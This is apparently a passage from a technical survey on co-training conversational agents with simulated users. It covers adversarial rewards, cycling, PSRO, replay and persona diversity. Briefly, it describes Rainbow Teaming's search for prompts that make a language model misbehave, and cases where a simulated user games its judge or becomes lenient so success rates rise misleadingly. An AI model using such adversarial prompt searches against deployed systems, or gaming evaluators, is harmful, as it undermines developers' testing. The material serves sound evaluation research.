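One could add the two rewards, so that the simulated customer receives $d(u) + \beta \log\frac{D(u)}{1-D(u)}$. With an up-to-date discriminator, this is the same problem as before with real customers in place of the reference model, so the best policy is $p_{\text{real}}(u)\,e^{d(u)/\beta}$, rescaled. If 5% of real customers hang up, the table at the start of this section applies unchanged. Because real customers sometimes hang up, the discriminator can only penalise hang-ups for being too frequent, and a strong enough reward for difficulty outweighs that penalty.

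If a validity check gives customers who hang up no reward, or a large penalty, only the cooperative and vague customers remain, and the same formula at $\beta = 0.1$ makes 88% of customers vague. The check removes behaviour that is realistic but useless for training, and the realism term keeps the remaining customers close to how people talk. The search in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* has the check and a reward for difficulty, but instead of a realism term it has only a judge's yes-or-no verdict on whether the user sounds real.

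*UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines realism and resistance to manipulation in one reward. The simulated user reasons privately before each reply, keeping track of its trust, emotion, patience and engagement. A language model scores the reply on several points, including whether it fits the user's character, whether it sounds like speech, and whether the user noticed and countered a manipulative tactic. The reward is the average of these scores. For testing, the researchers wrote 220 situations in which the agent tries one of 11 tricks, such as false urgency or an appeal to money already spent.

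Reinforcement learning made the 8-billion-parameter user somewhat more resistant and more natural. Its score for strategy rose from 56.9 to 60.0 out of 100, and the share of its replies with a robotic tone fell from 19.5% to 14.1%. In human comparisons of whole conversations, the 32-billion-parameter version won 55 times and lost 33 against its predecessor without reinforcement learning. Against DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model with a prompt, it won 44 times and lost 48. Agents for sales and for screening job candidates nevertheless did better after training with UserLM-R1 as the user than with DeepSeek-R1, especially with budget-conscious or exacting users.

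This reward makes the simulated user shrewder than the people it imitates, because it rewards spotting every trick, while plenty of real customers fall for "only two left at this price". Because the reward is an average, a clever counterattack can also offset an unnatural sentence. And since the reward doesn't depend on the agent's results, the user learns to resist manipulation in general rather than adapting to a particular agent's weaknesses.

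### Users who leave dull conversations

Another way to combine the two aims is to teach the simulated user when real people lose interest, then gradually make it less patient. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*. They collected 3.4 million dialogues between 250,000 players of an online game and its computer-controlled characters, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to simulate the players. Before each message, the model must mark whether the player continues or leaves.

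Fine-tuning changed when the simulated players left. Before fine-tuning, the correlation between the lengths of simulated and real players' conversations in the same situations was −0.46, so the simulated players tended to stay where real players left. Afterwards, it was 0.74.

The researchers then froze the player's weights and trained the game character with reinforcement learning. If $q$ is the model's probability of writing the marker for leaving, the character's reward for that turn is $1 - p$, where

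$$p = \min(2\alpha q,\ 1)$$

and the conversation ends when $p$ reaches 1. The strictness $\alpha$ starts at 1 and rises by 0.02 every ten steps, reaching 1.2 at step 100. A player with a 30% chance of leaving gives the character a reward of 0.40 at the start and 0.28 at the end. The player walks out at $q = 0.50$ at first, and at about 0.42 by step 100.

Because the simulated player doesn't learn, it can't start leaving arbitrarily. Real players still determine what counts as dull, and only the simulated player's tolerance for dullness changes. The drawback is that the simulated player adapts very little, because its strictness rises on a fixed schedule and would rise just as fast if the character made no progress.

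Rising strictness lengthened simulated conversations from an average of 4.12 to 4.47 exchanges. Five experts also talked to several versions of the character without knowing which was which. Their conversations lasted 4.95 exchanges with the fully trained character and 4.53 with one that had only imitated recorded dialogue, but the experts rated the two about equally engaging, at 2.77 and 2.79 on a four-point scale. Peng and colleagues didn't test rising strictness separately with people, so the extra length in the experts' conversations may come from other parts of the method. The reward would also need changing for a shop, where the best refund conversation is usually short.

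### Safeguards in MASP and SEAD

MASP and SEAD, both described earlier, allow a rough comparison between training a resisting user with safeguards and without them. Liu and colleagues trained MASP's charity user with both a KL penalty and a rationality reward. Its mean rationality scores in the three training rounds they report were 0.94, 0.87 and 0.88, where 1 means the judge accepted every reply. Dai and colleagues describe no realism reward for the run in which SEAD's role-play model collapsed.

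MASP's safeguards may not explain the difference, because the two experiments also used different tasks, models, rewards for resistance and measures. MASP's rationality scores come from the same kind of judge that rewarded the simulated user during training, so high scores may partly mean that the user had learned to satisfy that judge.

MASP's bargaining seller, which had no rationality reward, gives a better hint about which safeguard matters. It conceded for poor reasons even though its KL penalty was slightly stronger than that of the charity user of the same size ($\beta = 0.08$ versus $0.05$). As the formula suggests, a KL penalty this strong wasn't enough by itself to keep the seller sensible. However, bargaining and charity are different tasks, so the missing reward may not be the only cause.

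## Do agent and simulated user keep improving, or go round in circles?

An agent can succeed more often with the latest simulated customer without getting better at handling customers in general. It may just have swapped one habit for another that suits this customer. If the customer then changes back, the agent may too, and training can go on for weeks without producing a better agent.

### A loop in four steps

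Suppose the jacket agent has two habits to choose from. It can act at once, filing the return under whatever order number the customer gives, or it can verify first, by reading the order back and asking the customer to check it. The simulated customer is either impatient, and likely to leave if the agent asks questions, or mistaken about the order number. The agent's success rates are:

| | Impatient customer | Mistaken customer |
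|---|---|---|
| Agent acts at once | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Agent verifies first | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The customer has the adversarial reward, $R_U = -R_A$. The two sides take turns learning, and each finds its best response to the other's current behaviour. Training starts with an agent that acts at once and an impatient customer:

1. The customer becomes mistaken, and success falls from 0.9 to 0.2.
2. The agent learns to verify, and success rises to 0.8.
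3. The customer becomes impatient, and success falls to 0.3.
4. The agent goes back to acting at once, success returns to 0.9, and the loop starts again.

Each update improves the reward of the side being updated, but after a hundred loops the agent is the same as it was at the start. A developer who records the success rate only after the agent's updates will see it alternate between 0.8 and 0.9, which looks healthy.

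The loop has no resting point as long as each side sticks to a single habit, but there is a stable mix. If the agent acts at once with probability $x$, the customer can't gain by switching when both types give the same success rate:

$$0.9x + 0.3(1-x) = 0.2x + 0.8(1-x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \tfrac{5}{12}$$

The same calculation for the customer gives an even split between impatient and mistaken. With both sides mixing this way, the success rate is 0.55, and neither side can change it by switching strategy alone. The agent's mix guarantees it 0.55, while always acting at once guarantees only 0.2 and always verifying only 0.3.

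An agent that can tell the two customers apart does better than any mix of acting at once and verifying. It acts at once with impatient customers and verifies with mistaken ones, so it succeeds at least 80% of the time. Customers usually give clues, such as "just do it please" or "I think it was 4172?". An adversarial customer would learn to hide them, for example by sounding impatient when mistaken, and the agent would have to guess again.

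A strong enough KL penalty also stops this loop. Suppose both sides' reference models choose each option half the time, and each update moves a side all the way to its best response under the penalty. The swings then die out if the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is above about 0.3. At $\beta = 0.1$ they persist, with the agent acting immediately in 99.7% of conversations after one update and 0.3% after the next. Real updates are much smaller, and smaller updates need only a weaker penalty, so this threshold doesn't apply to real training.

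### Skills that fade without practice

Forgetting is a separate problem, although it can start a loop. If the simulator sends only mistaken customers for several thousand conversations to the agent that has learned to tell the customers apart, nothing rewards the agent for serving impatient ones quickly. The same weights control its behaviour with both kinds of customer, so updates that make it more careful with mistaken customers can make it more careful with everyone. Its success with mistaken customers might stay at 0.8 while its success with impatient ones falls from 0.9 towards 0.3.

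Training then rewards the adversarial customer for becoming impatient again. One agent could have satisfied both kinds of customer here, whereas in the first example the agent had to give up one habit to adopt the other. This loop begins only because the agent stopped getting practice with one kind of customer during training.

### Testing every saved agent with every saved user

A developer can look for both problems by saving the agent and the simulated user after each round and trying every agent with every user. Let $M_{ij}$ be the success rate of the agent from round $i$ with the user from round $j$. If each round begins with a new customer and the agent then adapts to it, the loop above produces this table:

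| | User 1 (impatient) | User 2 (mistaken) | User 3 (impatient) | User 4 (mistaken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2 | 0.3 | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Agent 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.9** | 0.2 |
| Agent 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | **0.8** |

An ordinary training log contains only the bold figures, but the loop is visible only in the rest of the table. Agent 1 does much better than agent 2 with user 3, which came after both agents. If training were making steady progress, agent 2 would normally do at least as well as agent 1 with a later user.

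Forgetting shows up below and to the left of the bold figures, where newer agents meet older users. For the latest agent, $K$, the loss with user $j$ is

$$F_j = \max_{i<K} M_{ij} - M_{Kj}$$

Agent 4's score with user 1 has dropped by 0.6. In a run with forgetting but no cycling, scores would drop like this, and old agents would still do badly with new users.

With 20 saved versions each of the agent and the simulated user, and 100 conversations per pair, the full table requires 40,000 conversations, about as many as 39 of Qian and colleagues' training steps. The sampling error on each entry can be ten percentage points either way, so the table will show only large reversals. In 2022, Liu, Ou and colleagues made a small table of this kind with three agents and two simulated users, but used it to compare training methods rather than successive rounds.

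### Replaying old users

The remedy that needs the fewest extra resources is to keep old simulated users and bring them back during training. In IB-RL, the method of Wang, Cai and colleagues, the current salesperson and the current customer talk to each other in 70% of iterations. In 20% the salesperson meets an old customer, and in 10% the customer meets an old salesperson. The old versions aren't updated, so the main extra requirement is storage, about 18 gigabytes for a 9-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter.

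Replay works better against forgetting than against cycling. Suppose 80% of the agent's conversations are with the newest customer, who is mistaken, and 20% are with an old customer, who is impatient. An agent that can't tell them apart succeeds 70% of the time if it always verifies and 34% if it always acts at once, so it still switches completely to verifying. Acting at once works better only when more than half the conversations are with impatient customers. An agent that can tell them apart succeeds 82% of the time, and the replayed conversations reward it for keeping both skills.

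Old partners are also useful when the two sides cooperate. *PopGen* (2026) describes Fictitious Co-Play, a method for cooperative games in which the agent's partners include copies saved partway through their training, so that the agent meets a range of skill levels. Gul and colleagues similarly retrain UserLM-2.0's discriminator, a classifier, partly on older simulated messages.

### Learning against the whole past

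Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, gives the past much more weight. In every round, each side finds its best response to the average of all the other side's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages approach a stable mix of strategies.

The jacket game starts again with an agent that acts at once and an impatient customer. Both sides update together, and each keeps its last move when two moves are equally good. After 20 rounds, the agent has acted at once eight times and the customer has been impatient 13 times, compared with 8.3 and 10 under the stable mix. So far only the agent's average is close, and each side is repeating the same move for longer and longer stretches.

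Only the averages converge. In round 20 the agent acts immediately in every conversation, so deploying that version would give the worst case of 0.2. Deploying the average means choosing one of the saved agents at random for each conversation, or training one network to imitate them all. Fictitious self-play, which Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver introduced in 2015, makes the idea practical for larger games by using reinforcement learning to approximate the best responses and supervised learning to approximate the average.

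### Solving the table as training goes on

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, use the table of saved agents and users to decide whom to train against. An "oracle" here is a training run that looks for a best response. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Test every saved agent with every saved user and fill in the table.
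2. Calculate a stable mix of agents and a stable mix of users from the table.
3. Train a new agent against the mix of users, and a new user against the mix of agents.
4. Add both to the table and repeat until neither new policy improves on the old ones.

If the table starts with only an agent that acts at once and an impatient user, the first user added is a mistaken one. The user mix then consists entirely of mistaken users, so the next agent added verifies. Once the table contains both agents and both users, step 2 gives the 5/12 and one-half calculated earlier, and a success rate of 0.55.

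The next training run can escape the dilemma by training a new agent against an even split of the two customers. Either fixed habit scores 0.55 against that split, while an agent that learns to tell the customers apart scores 0.85. Once that agent is added to the table, the user's best strategy is to be mistaken every time, and success is 0.8. Ordinary alternation doesn't teach the agent to tell the customers apart, because the agent never meets both in the same round.

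Changing the rule in step 2 turns PSRO into older methods. It becomes the four-step loop if all the weight is on the newest opponent, and a form of fictitious play if every past opponent has equal weight. In the 2017 experiments, on small coordination games and a competitive game with hidden information, PSRO also reduced joint policy correlation, in which agents that learn independently come to depend on the partners they trained with. IB-RL's static-counterpart mismatch is a related problem in which the partner is frozen.

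Training takes far more compute than testing. Going from 19 agents and 19 users to 20 of each adds 39 pairs to the table. At 100 conversations per pair, that is 3,900 conversations, fewer than Qian and colleagues use in four training steps. Training the new agent and the new user takes a full reinforcement learning run each.

### Leagues

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, used a league of players with different roles. The main players trained against themselves and against saved players from the whole league, most often those they tended to lose to. Some "exploiters" trained only to find weaknesses in the current main players, while others trained to find weaknesses shared across the league. DeepMind trained 12 players in parallel, each on 32 Google TPU chips for 44 days, and saved almost 900 versions.

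A league for customer service could have one simulated customer that trains alongside the agent and a second that periodically restarts from scratch and looks for something the agent handles badly. Such a league has no general proof of convergence like Robinson's. An archived customer who always hangs up would also make every agent fail, so a matching rule that favours the hardest opponents would choose that customer most often. To avoid this, the trainer would have to screen the archive for validity or choose opponents by regret.

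### Why the guarantees weaken for language models

Fictitious play and PSRO have their strongest guarantees in two-player zero-sum games. Rewarding the simulated customer for rational or realistic behaviour, as MASP does, means the game is no longer zero-sum. Without that reward, the customer can always hang up, which reduces the agent's guaranteed success rate to zero.

The proofs also assume exact best responses, which a GRPO run may not find. PSRO is certain to finish in a finite game because, at worst, it eventually adds every policy to the table. A language model has too many possible policies for this to happen in practice, since it can answer each of countless message histories in countless ways. Errors in the table can also shift the calculated mix towards a simulated user that seemed difficult only by chance in a sample of a hundred conversations.

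Even an exact solution would guarantee the agent's performance only with customers that the simulator can produce, not with real people who behave unlike any of them.

### What the training curves show

Researchers who train language models on both sides have more often inferred cycling from unstable runs than measured it. Liu and colleagues update each side of MASP against the other's current version and describe no pool of old opponents. They report only three rounds, too few to reveal this kind of loop.

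Wang, Cai and colleagues come closest to measuring a cycle. Their 9-billion-parameter salesperson trained for 90 iterations with two stabilisers. One was the replay of old opponents described above, and the other was to update the customer half as often as the salesperson, at a tenth of the learning rate. With neither stabiliser, the salesperson's reward began to fall after about 25 iterations, its messages became repetitive templates, and the researchers stopped the run at iteration 39. They removed both stabilisers together because separate tests would have cost too much, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of replay. The failed run also looks more like collapse than cycling, since the reward never recovered.

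In the full run, the salesperson's average reward rose from 0.30 to 0.32, fell to about 0.25, and then recovered to above its starting level. The customer's reward for realism and sensible decisions fell to 0.63 and later rose to about 0.85. These curves alone can't establish the researchers' conclusion that both sides improved, because one dip and recovery could equally be part of a repeating cycle.

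In a more useful test, reported in one column of the table, the researchers paired successive versions of the salesperson with a fixed customer that had only been trained to imitate real calls. A salesperson trained against a frozen customer improved and then levelled off, while one trained jointly with its customer improved and then got worse. Wang, Cai and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the salesperson was adapting to its changing partner rather than memorising a fixed one, but forgetting would produce the same pattern. Despite this decline, the jointly trained salesperson did best with the held-out GPT-5.5 customer.

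They also compared the wording of different versions of the customer, all talking to the same early salesperson. The average similarity between early and late versions was about 0.74, while late versions were more similar to each other, at about 0.86. If the customer had gone full circle, some late versions should have resembled the early ones again, so the lower similarity between early and late versions is modest evidence against a large loop. However, a customer can return to an old tactic in new words. The high similarity among late versions also suggests that the customer had mostly stopped changing.

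Yu and colleagues train their agent against a population of learning simulators, which should make loops less likely because a change in one simulator's tactics affects only part of the agent's training. Their agent's gains with held-out simulators and real users are good evidence about the final agent, but an agent that went through loops during training can still score well at the end.

### An editor that put most things back

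In *EAU* (October 2026), the meta-agent that revises the training set-up is a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. In the main coding test, half the simulated user's behaviour came from a language model and half from written rules that the meta-agent could edit. The meta-agent also kept notes on what it had tried and used them in later runs.

The test was ColBench, in which an agent writes a Python function from an incomplete description and has to question a simulated colleague who can see the finished code. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with the full system solved 60.0% of the tasks, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier method and 20.0% for ordinary PPO. When a coding agent was told to improve the training without the rule-based user or the instructions for editing during a run, the score was only 20.7%.

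The gain is large, but little of it can come from a user that kept getting harder. The change log for two ColBench runs includes these experiments on the user:

| Change to the simulated user | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three facts per reply instead of one | Replies of 837 characters gave away the solution | Reversed |
| Volunteers information more often | Success rose, but the agent's question rate fell from 40% to 26% | Reversed |
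| Looser matching of questions to facts | No effect larger than the noise | Returned to the original setting |

The second experiment shows that a rising success rate can be misleading. The simulated user had become more lenient, and the agent was learning to ask fewer questions. The coding agent noticed the drop in questions and undid the change. A rule based only on success rate would have kept it.

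The split between the language model and the written rules stayed at one half throughout. Using that split without any editing raised success only from 20.0% to 21.3%, well within the variation between repeated evaluations. The log also records a repair to a faulty counter that had left 41% of conversations deadlocked. The simulated user's settings did go round in a circle, but these were deliberate experiments, and keeping a written record of them is a reasonable way to avoid repeating mistakes. The log doesn't show which changes produced the final gain. The comparison also leaves out the resources used by the coding agent and the earlier runs, and the system was allowed up to five runs in total.

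### Practising what the agent used to do well

*CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses signs of forgetting to decide what an agent should practise next. It tracks the agent's recent scores on each task, from 0 to 1, and flags forgetting when the agent scores below 0.5 on a task where at least one recent score was 0.5 or more. The system adapts tasks rather than simulated users, but a trainer could use the same signal to choose which earlier simulated users to bring back.

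A language model then reads the failed attempt, explores the same environment for related situations, and writes new tasks. The system runs each task's proposed solution before adding the task to the training set. A mixture of successes and failures within one group of attempts also triggers new tasks, as do actions that the agent rarely tries.

Yang and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter agent on AppWorld, where it operates simulated apps, and on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use:

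| Training tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of generated tasks | 43.3% |
| New tasks from random exploration | 45.4% |
| New tasks from all three signals | 49.4% |
| The same, without forgetting signals | 45.2% |

Leaving out either of the other signals lowered performance by about two points, so forgetting signals contributed the most, even though mixed results were the most common signal. The feedback steps took up 10% to 13% of the training time. On AppWorld, the success rate of the agent with fixed tasks rose from 0.17 to 0.29 during training and then fell to 0.23, while the full system's agent went from 0.21 to 0.35.

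However, an agent can trigger the signal without having forgotten anything. Suppose it has always succeeded at a task half the time and has four earlier scores on the list. It will trigger the signal on 47% of its attempts, because it often fails after a lucky success. The experiment therefore supports extra practice near recent failures, but it doesn't show how much the agent had forgotten. Retesting a task several times before recording a signal would distinguish forgetting from chance failures, but it would require more conversations.

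### A user with a fixed right answer

Some pairs have no reason to cycle, because the simulated user's best behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's habits. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Agentic Recommender Systems*, train a recommender and a simulated user together in a system called CoARS. The recommender picks a film, song or instrument from 20 candidates and gives its reasons. The user responds with an acceptance score $s$ from 0 to 1. Let $h$ be 1 if the item is the one the real person chose next, and 0 otherwise. Leaving out a small adjustment for the opinions of similar users, the rewards for a turn are

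$$R_{\text{rec}} = (2h-1)(0.5+0.5s)\,D, \qquad R_{\text{user}} = (2h-1)(2s-1)$$

where $D$ makes later mistakes more costly. The user gets the full reward of 1 by completely accepting the right item or completely rejecting a wrong one. That remains its best policy however the recommender behaves, so the recommender has a steady target. The recorded choice also prevents the pair from raising both rewards by agreeing on a wrong item.

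With 8-billion-parameter models, CoARS put the right item first in 22% of cases for music, 26% for films and 35% for instruments, compared with 20%, 17% and 22% for RecoWorld, an earlier method that trains only the recommender. Joint training isn't the only difference, because CoARS also gives each agent word-by-word feedback from its own past conversations. But CoARS's recommender did worse on all three datasets when the researchers left the simulated user untrained, which is more direct evidence that training the user helped.

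The simulated user is less convincing. The researchers showed it one item the real person had chosen and three others, and scored its decisions to accept or reject each one by F1, which combines the share of its acceptances that were right with the share of right items it accepted. It scored between 0.30 and 0.38, higher than every other method in the comparison, but a user that accepted everything would have scored 0.40 if the researchers calculated F1 for acceptances in the usual way.

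## How can the simulated users be kept varied?

Bringing back old simulated customers helps an agent only if those customers differed from one another, and training the simulator on a single score tends to make them alike. Suppose the jacket agent fails with 40% of customers who have forgotten their order number, 39% of those in a hurry and 35% of those who keep changing the subject. The agent needs practice with all three, but a simulator rewarded for the agent's failures gets the most reward by always playing the forgetful customer.

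A weak KL penalty does little to prevent this. At a coefficient of 0.001, the one-point difference between forgetful and hurried customers would lead the simulator's best policy to multiply the odds of forgetfulness by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Real training stops far short of that.

Searching over prompts also makes the simulated users less varied. StressSim, from *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, keeps the highest-scoring instructions for each task. This suits a search for the worst case, but it doesn't produce a varied population to train on.

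### Personas that change only the words

Putting a different persona in each prompt, such as an impatient commuter or a chatty pensioner, may not make simulated users behave differently, because a language model can mention its persona without acting on it. A customer who writes "As a busy commuter, I'd like to return my jacket" and then calmly answers nine questions is still a soft user. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with the people they were meant to imitate. The simulators averaged 3.62 for repeating their persona text, compared with 1.36 for people. Different simulated users talking about the same subject were also much more alike than different people were.

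*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) measured behaviour by reducing each conversation to 19 numbers, including words per turn, how early the user gave identifying details and how often the user pushed back. The researchers then scored, from 0 to 1, how well a group of simulated users covered the range of real users' behaviour. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, ten personas written by a language model raised coverage only from 0.05 to 0.10, while groups of real people scored 0.61. On the coding tasks of ColBench, the personas lowered coverage from 0.57 to 0.35.

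Personas can also slide back towards the default assistant voice during long conversations, according to evidence cited in *Back in Style* (2026). The paper argues that a persona consists of observable language, so a trainer should look for it in the transcript rather than the profile.

### Missing customers and invented ones

A simulated population can leave out people who exist or include people who don't. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measure these errors separately. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation, and a clustering program sorts the descriptions into 500 groups. If $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the shares of real and simulated conversations in group $c$, the two measures are

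$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

The first, forward KL, is large when simulated users lack a behaviour that real users show. The second, backward KL, is large when they often do something that real users hardly ever do. In this example, simulator A almost never plays a forgetful customer, and simulator B too often writes in verse:

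| | Real customers | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 50% | 52% | 45% |
| Detailed | 45% | 47.8% | 40% |
| Forgetful | 4.9% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Writes in verse | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Forward KL | | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Backward KL | | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators with real users. On coding tasks, the forward KL divergence was 0.025 between two sets of real users and 0.261 between real users and GPT-5.4, one of the closest simulators. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as close, but it missed terse, businesslike messages and added too many thanks and greetings.

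Many of the 24 models behaved alike, so using several models doesn't guarantee variety. Choosing at random between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for each conversation matched real users slightly better than using either model alone. Mixing Claude Haiku 4.5 with gemma-4-31B, a similar but better simulator, was worse than using gemma-4-31B alone.

How close a simulator looks to real users also depends on what is clustered. When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, because the conversations shared vocabulary and subject matter.

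### A grid of customers

Quality-diversity search looks for a good candidate of every kind instead of one best candidate. The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, illustrate with a search for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight. It works as follows:

1. Choose some dimensions of behaviour and divide each into levels, which gives a grid of cells.
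2. Test some random candidates and store the best one found for each cell.
3. Pick a stored candidate at random and make an altered copy, called a mutation.
4. Test the copy to measure both its behaviour and its quality.
5. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. Otherwise discard it, and return to step 3.

For the jacket customer, one dimension could be patience, measured by how many questions the customer answers before leaving: up to two, three to five, or six or more. The other could be disclosure, measured by whether the first message includes one, two, three or all four of these details: the problem, the order number, the delivery date and the wish for a refund to the card. Three levels of patience and four of disclosure make 12 cells.

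Each candidate is a set of instructions for the model that plays the customer. Its quality is its regret, estimated from ten conversations with the trained agent and ten with a strong reference agent. A candidate must also pass a validity check. Suppose the first candidates fill eight cells:

| | One detail | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low patience | empty | 0.35 | empty | 0.10 |
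| Medium patience | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| High patience | empty | 0.20 | 0.10 | empty |

The program picks the customer with medium patience who gives one detail. A language model adds "You are about to board a train, so leave after two questions" to the instructions. In the test, the new customer opens with "the jacket doesn't fit" and leaves after two questions. The reference agent succeeds six times out of ten by asking for everything in one message, while the trained agent succeeds twice. The new customer's regret is 0.40, and it goes into the empty cell at the top left.

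Next, the program picks the customer with low patience who gives two details and has a regret of 0.35. It makes a copy that misremembers the delivery date. The copy turns out to answer four questions while checking the date, so it belongs in the cell for medium patience and two details. Its regret of 0.30 is lower than its parent's, but it competes only with the customer already in that cell, whose regret is 0.25. The copy replaces that customer, and the parent stays in its own cell.

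Two numbers summarise the archive. If $q_c$ is the quality of the customer in cell $c$, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{filled cells}}{\text{all cells}}, \qquad \text{total quality} = \sum_{\text{filled } c} q_c$$

The first mutation raises coverage from 8/12 to 9/12 and total quality from 1.50 to 1.90. The second leaves coverage unchanged and raises total quality to 1.95. A search for the single most difficult customer would have kept only the one about to board a train, giving coverage of 1/12 and total quality of 0.40.

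Some kinds of customer can never score high on regret, and some cells may be impossible to fill. Mouret and Clune also use a measure that allows for both problems. It divides the quality of each cell's occupant by the best ever found for that cell, then averages the results. An empty cell counts as 0, unless no run has ever filled it, in which case it is left out.

In experiments with small neural networks, the best network MAP-Elites found outperformed the best one from a search that aimed only for performance. Many of the best networks descended from networks in distant parts of the grid, which a narrower search would have discarded. The archive also prevents one form of cycling, because it records which kinds of behaviour the search has already visited.

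Simulated customers need regular retesting, because one lucky test could let a customer who confirms the return at random hold a cell indefinitely, and because scores go out of date as the agent learns. Retesting 12 customers takes 240 conversations, less than a quarter of one training step in Qian and colleagues' set-up.

### From random changes to directed ones

Random changes work for robot designs but mostly ruin English sentences. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapts MAP-Elites to search for prompts that make a language model misbehave, and uses a second language model to write the mutations. The program first chooses a target cell, favouring cells that hold weak prompts, then tells the second model how to rewrite a parent prompt to fit that cell. A judge compares the new prompt with the one already there. The method uses comparisons instead of scores because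 once prompts reach the top of a fixed scale, scores can't show further improvement.

The program also discards any copy whose wording is too close to its parent's. Without this filter, the search reused effective prompts across many cells, and measured overlap between the stored prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

In one harmless test, the method looked for trivia questions that a small model answered wrongly, judged against a larger model's answers. The grid sorted the questions by topic, question word and length. The search filled 97% of the cells, with an average quality of 0.91. Writing every question from scratch filled 90% of the cells, with an average quality of 0.79.

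Choosing the cell in advance avoids a measurement, but a simulated customer may not behave as requested. If the program is set to generate an impatient customer and produces one who writes "hurry up" but then patiently answers nine questions, the archive will still list that customer as impatient.

### Programs that write personas

An archive of simulated users built for one situation, such as jacket refunds, is of little use in another, such as airline bookings. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) evolves a program that can write varied personas for any situation. The program first places 25 personas at different points along dimensions such as budget or diet, then expands each into a full description. The personas answer a questionnaire, and the search favours programs whose personas give widely spread answers. On questionnaires kept for testing, the best program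 covered 82% of the possible range, compared with 73% for the best alternative.

Personas could give varied answers that no real person would give, so Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 personas with 1,000 real responses to a personality test that the search had never used. They found that 98% of the personas fell within the human range. Together, the personas covered 62.9% of that range, compared with 51.5% for personas based on US population statistics and 28.1% for personas consisting only of a name. The name-only personas all fell within the human range because they clustered near the average, which shows that a set of personas can be realistic without being varied.

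Answering a questionnaire is also different from holding a conversation. In a simulated car accident, the evolved personas showed frustration, while the others stayed polite even after a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. But this comparison was qualitative, and none of the tests had a persona pursue a refund over several turns with a tool-using agent.

PPol, the method in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, uses complete conversations to evolve a program that writes personas. Its score combines a classifier's estimate of how human the simulated users seem with a measure of coverage based on two distances. The distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one is large when the personas miss a kind of person found in the real data. The distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one is large when the personas include a kind of person not found there.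 PPol uses MAP-Elites to store the programs in a grid sorted by humanness and coverage, so the cells contain different ways of writing personas rather than different customers.

The evolved program raised coverage on the retail tasks to 0.60, close to the 0.61 for people, although this compares ten simulated users per task with three people. Its instructions describe what users do more than what they are like, for example "answer only one requested field at a time". Human judges thought its users were people 80.4% of the time, about the same rate as for real people, compared with 46.5% for the ordinary simulator. The search reached similar coverage when it started with only polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient users, so the difficult behaviour didn't depend on the researchers suggesting it.

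### Training with many users

*Strength Lies in Differences!* gives the clearest comparison of training with one simulated user and with many. Its method, TRIP, trains a small planner that chooses the agent's next tactic when bargaining over a price or persuading someone to donate to charity. The researchers combined five personality traits with four decision-making styles to make 20 categories of user, and gave every user a list of ways to resist. They trained the planner with 40 such users and tested it with 300. Some versions of the planner also received a language model's guess about what the user was thinking.

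| Users in training | Bargaining, without guess | Bargaining, with guess | Charity, without guess | Charity, with guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 57.7% | 32.3% | 44.0% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 67.0% | 47.0% | 47.3% |
| 40 | 69.9% | 68.9% | 51.3% | 55.3% |

Training with more users gave better results in every column. The gain from one user to ten may be partly due to personas rather than variety, because the single user had no persona while all the test users did. Comparing ten users with 40 is a cleaner test, but the gains are smaller. If each charity figure comes from 300 conversations, as the fractions suggest, the margin of error on a difference is about eight points, as large as the biggest gain from ten users to 40. The test users also came from the same 20 categories as the training users, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would handle a new kind of person.

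Average success may not show which users benefit. In the charity task, training with one user raised success with "behavioural" decision-makers by 37 points over an untrained agent, but lowered it by two points with "directive" ones. Variety slowed early learning, so agents trained with many users lagged behind the others for the first 400 conversations, but overtook them after about 500.

With GRPO, the trainer has to vary users between groups and not within them. Otherwise, the advantages will partly reflect which user the agent got. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* therefore assigns one persona to each group and draws a new one for the next group.

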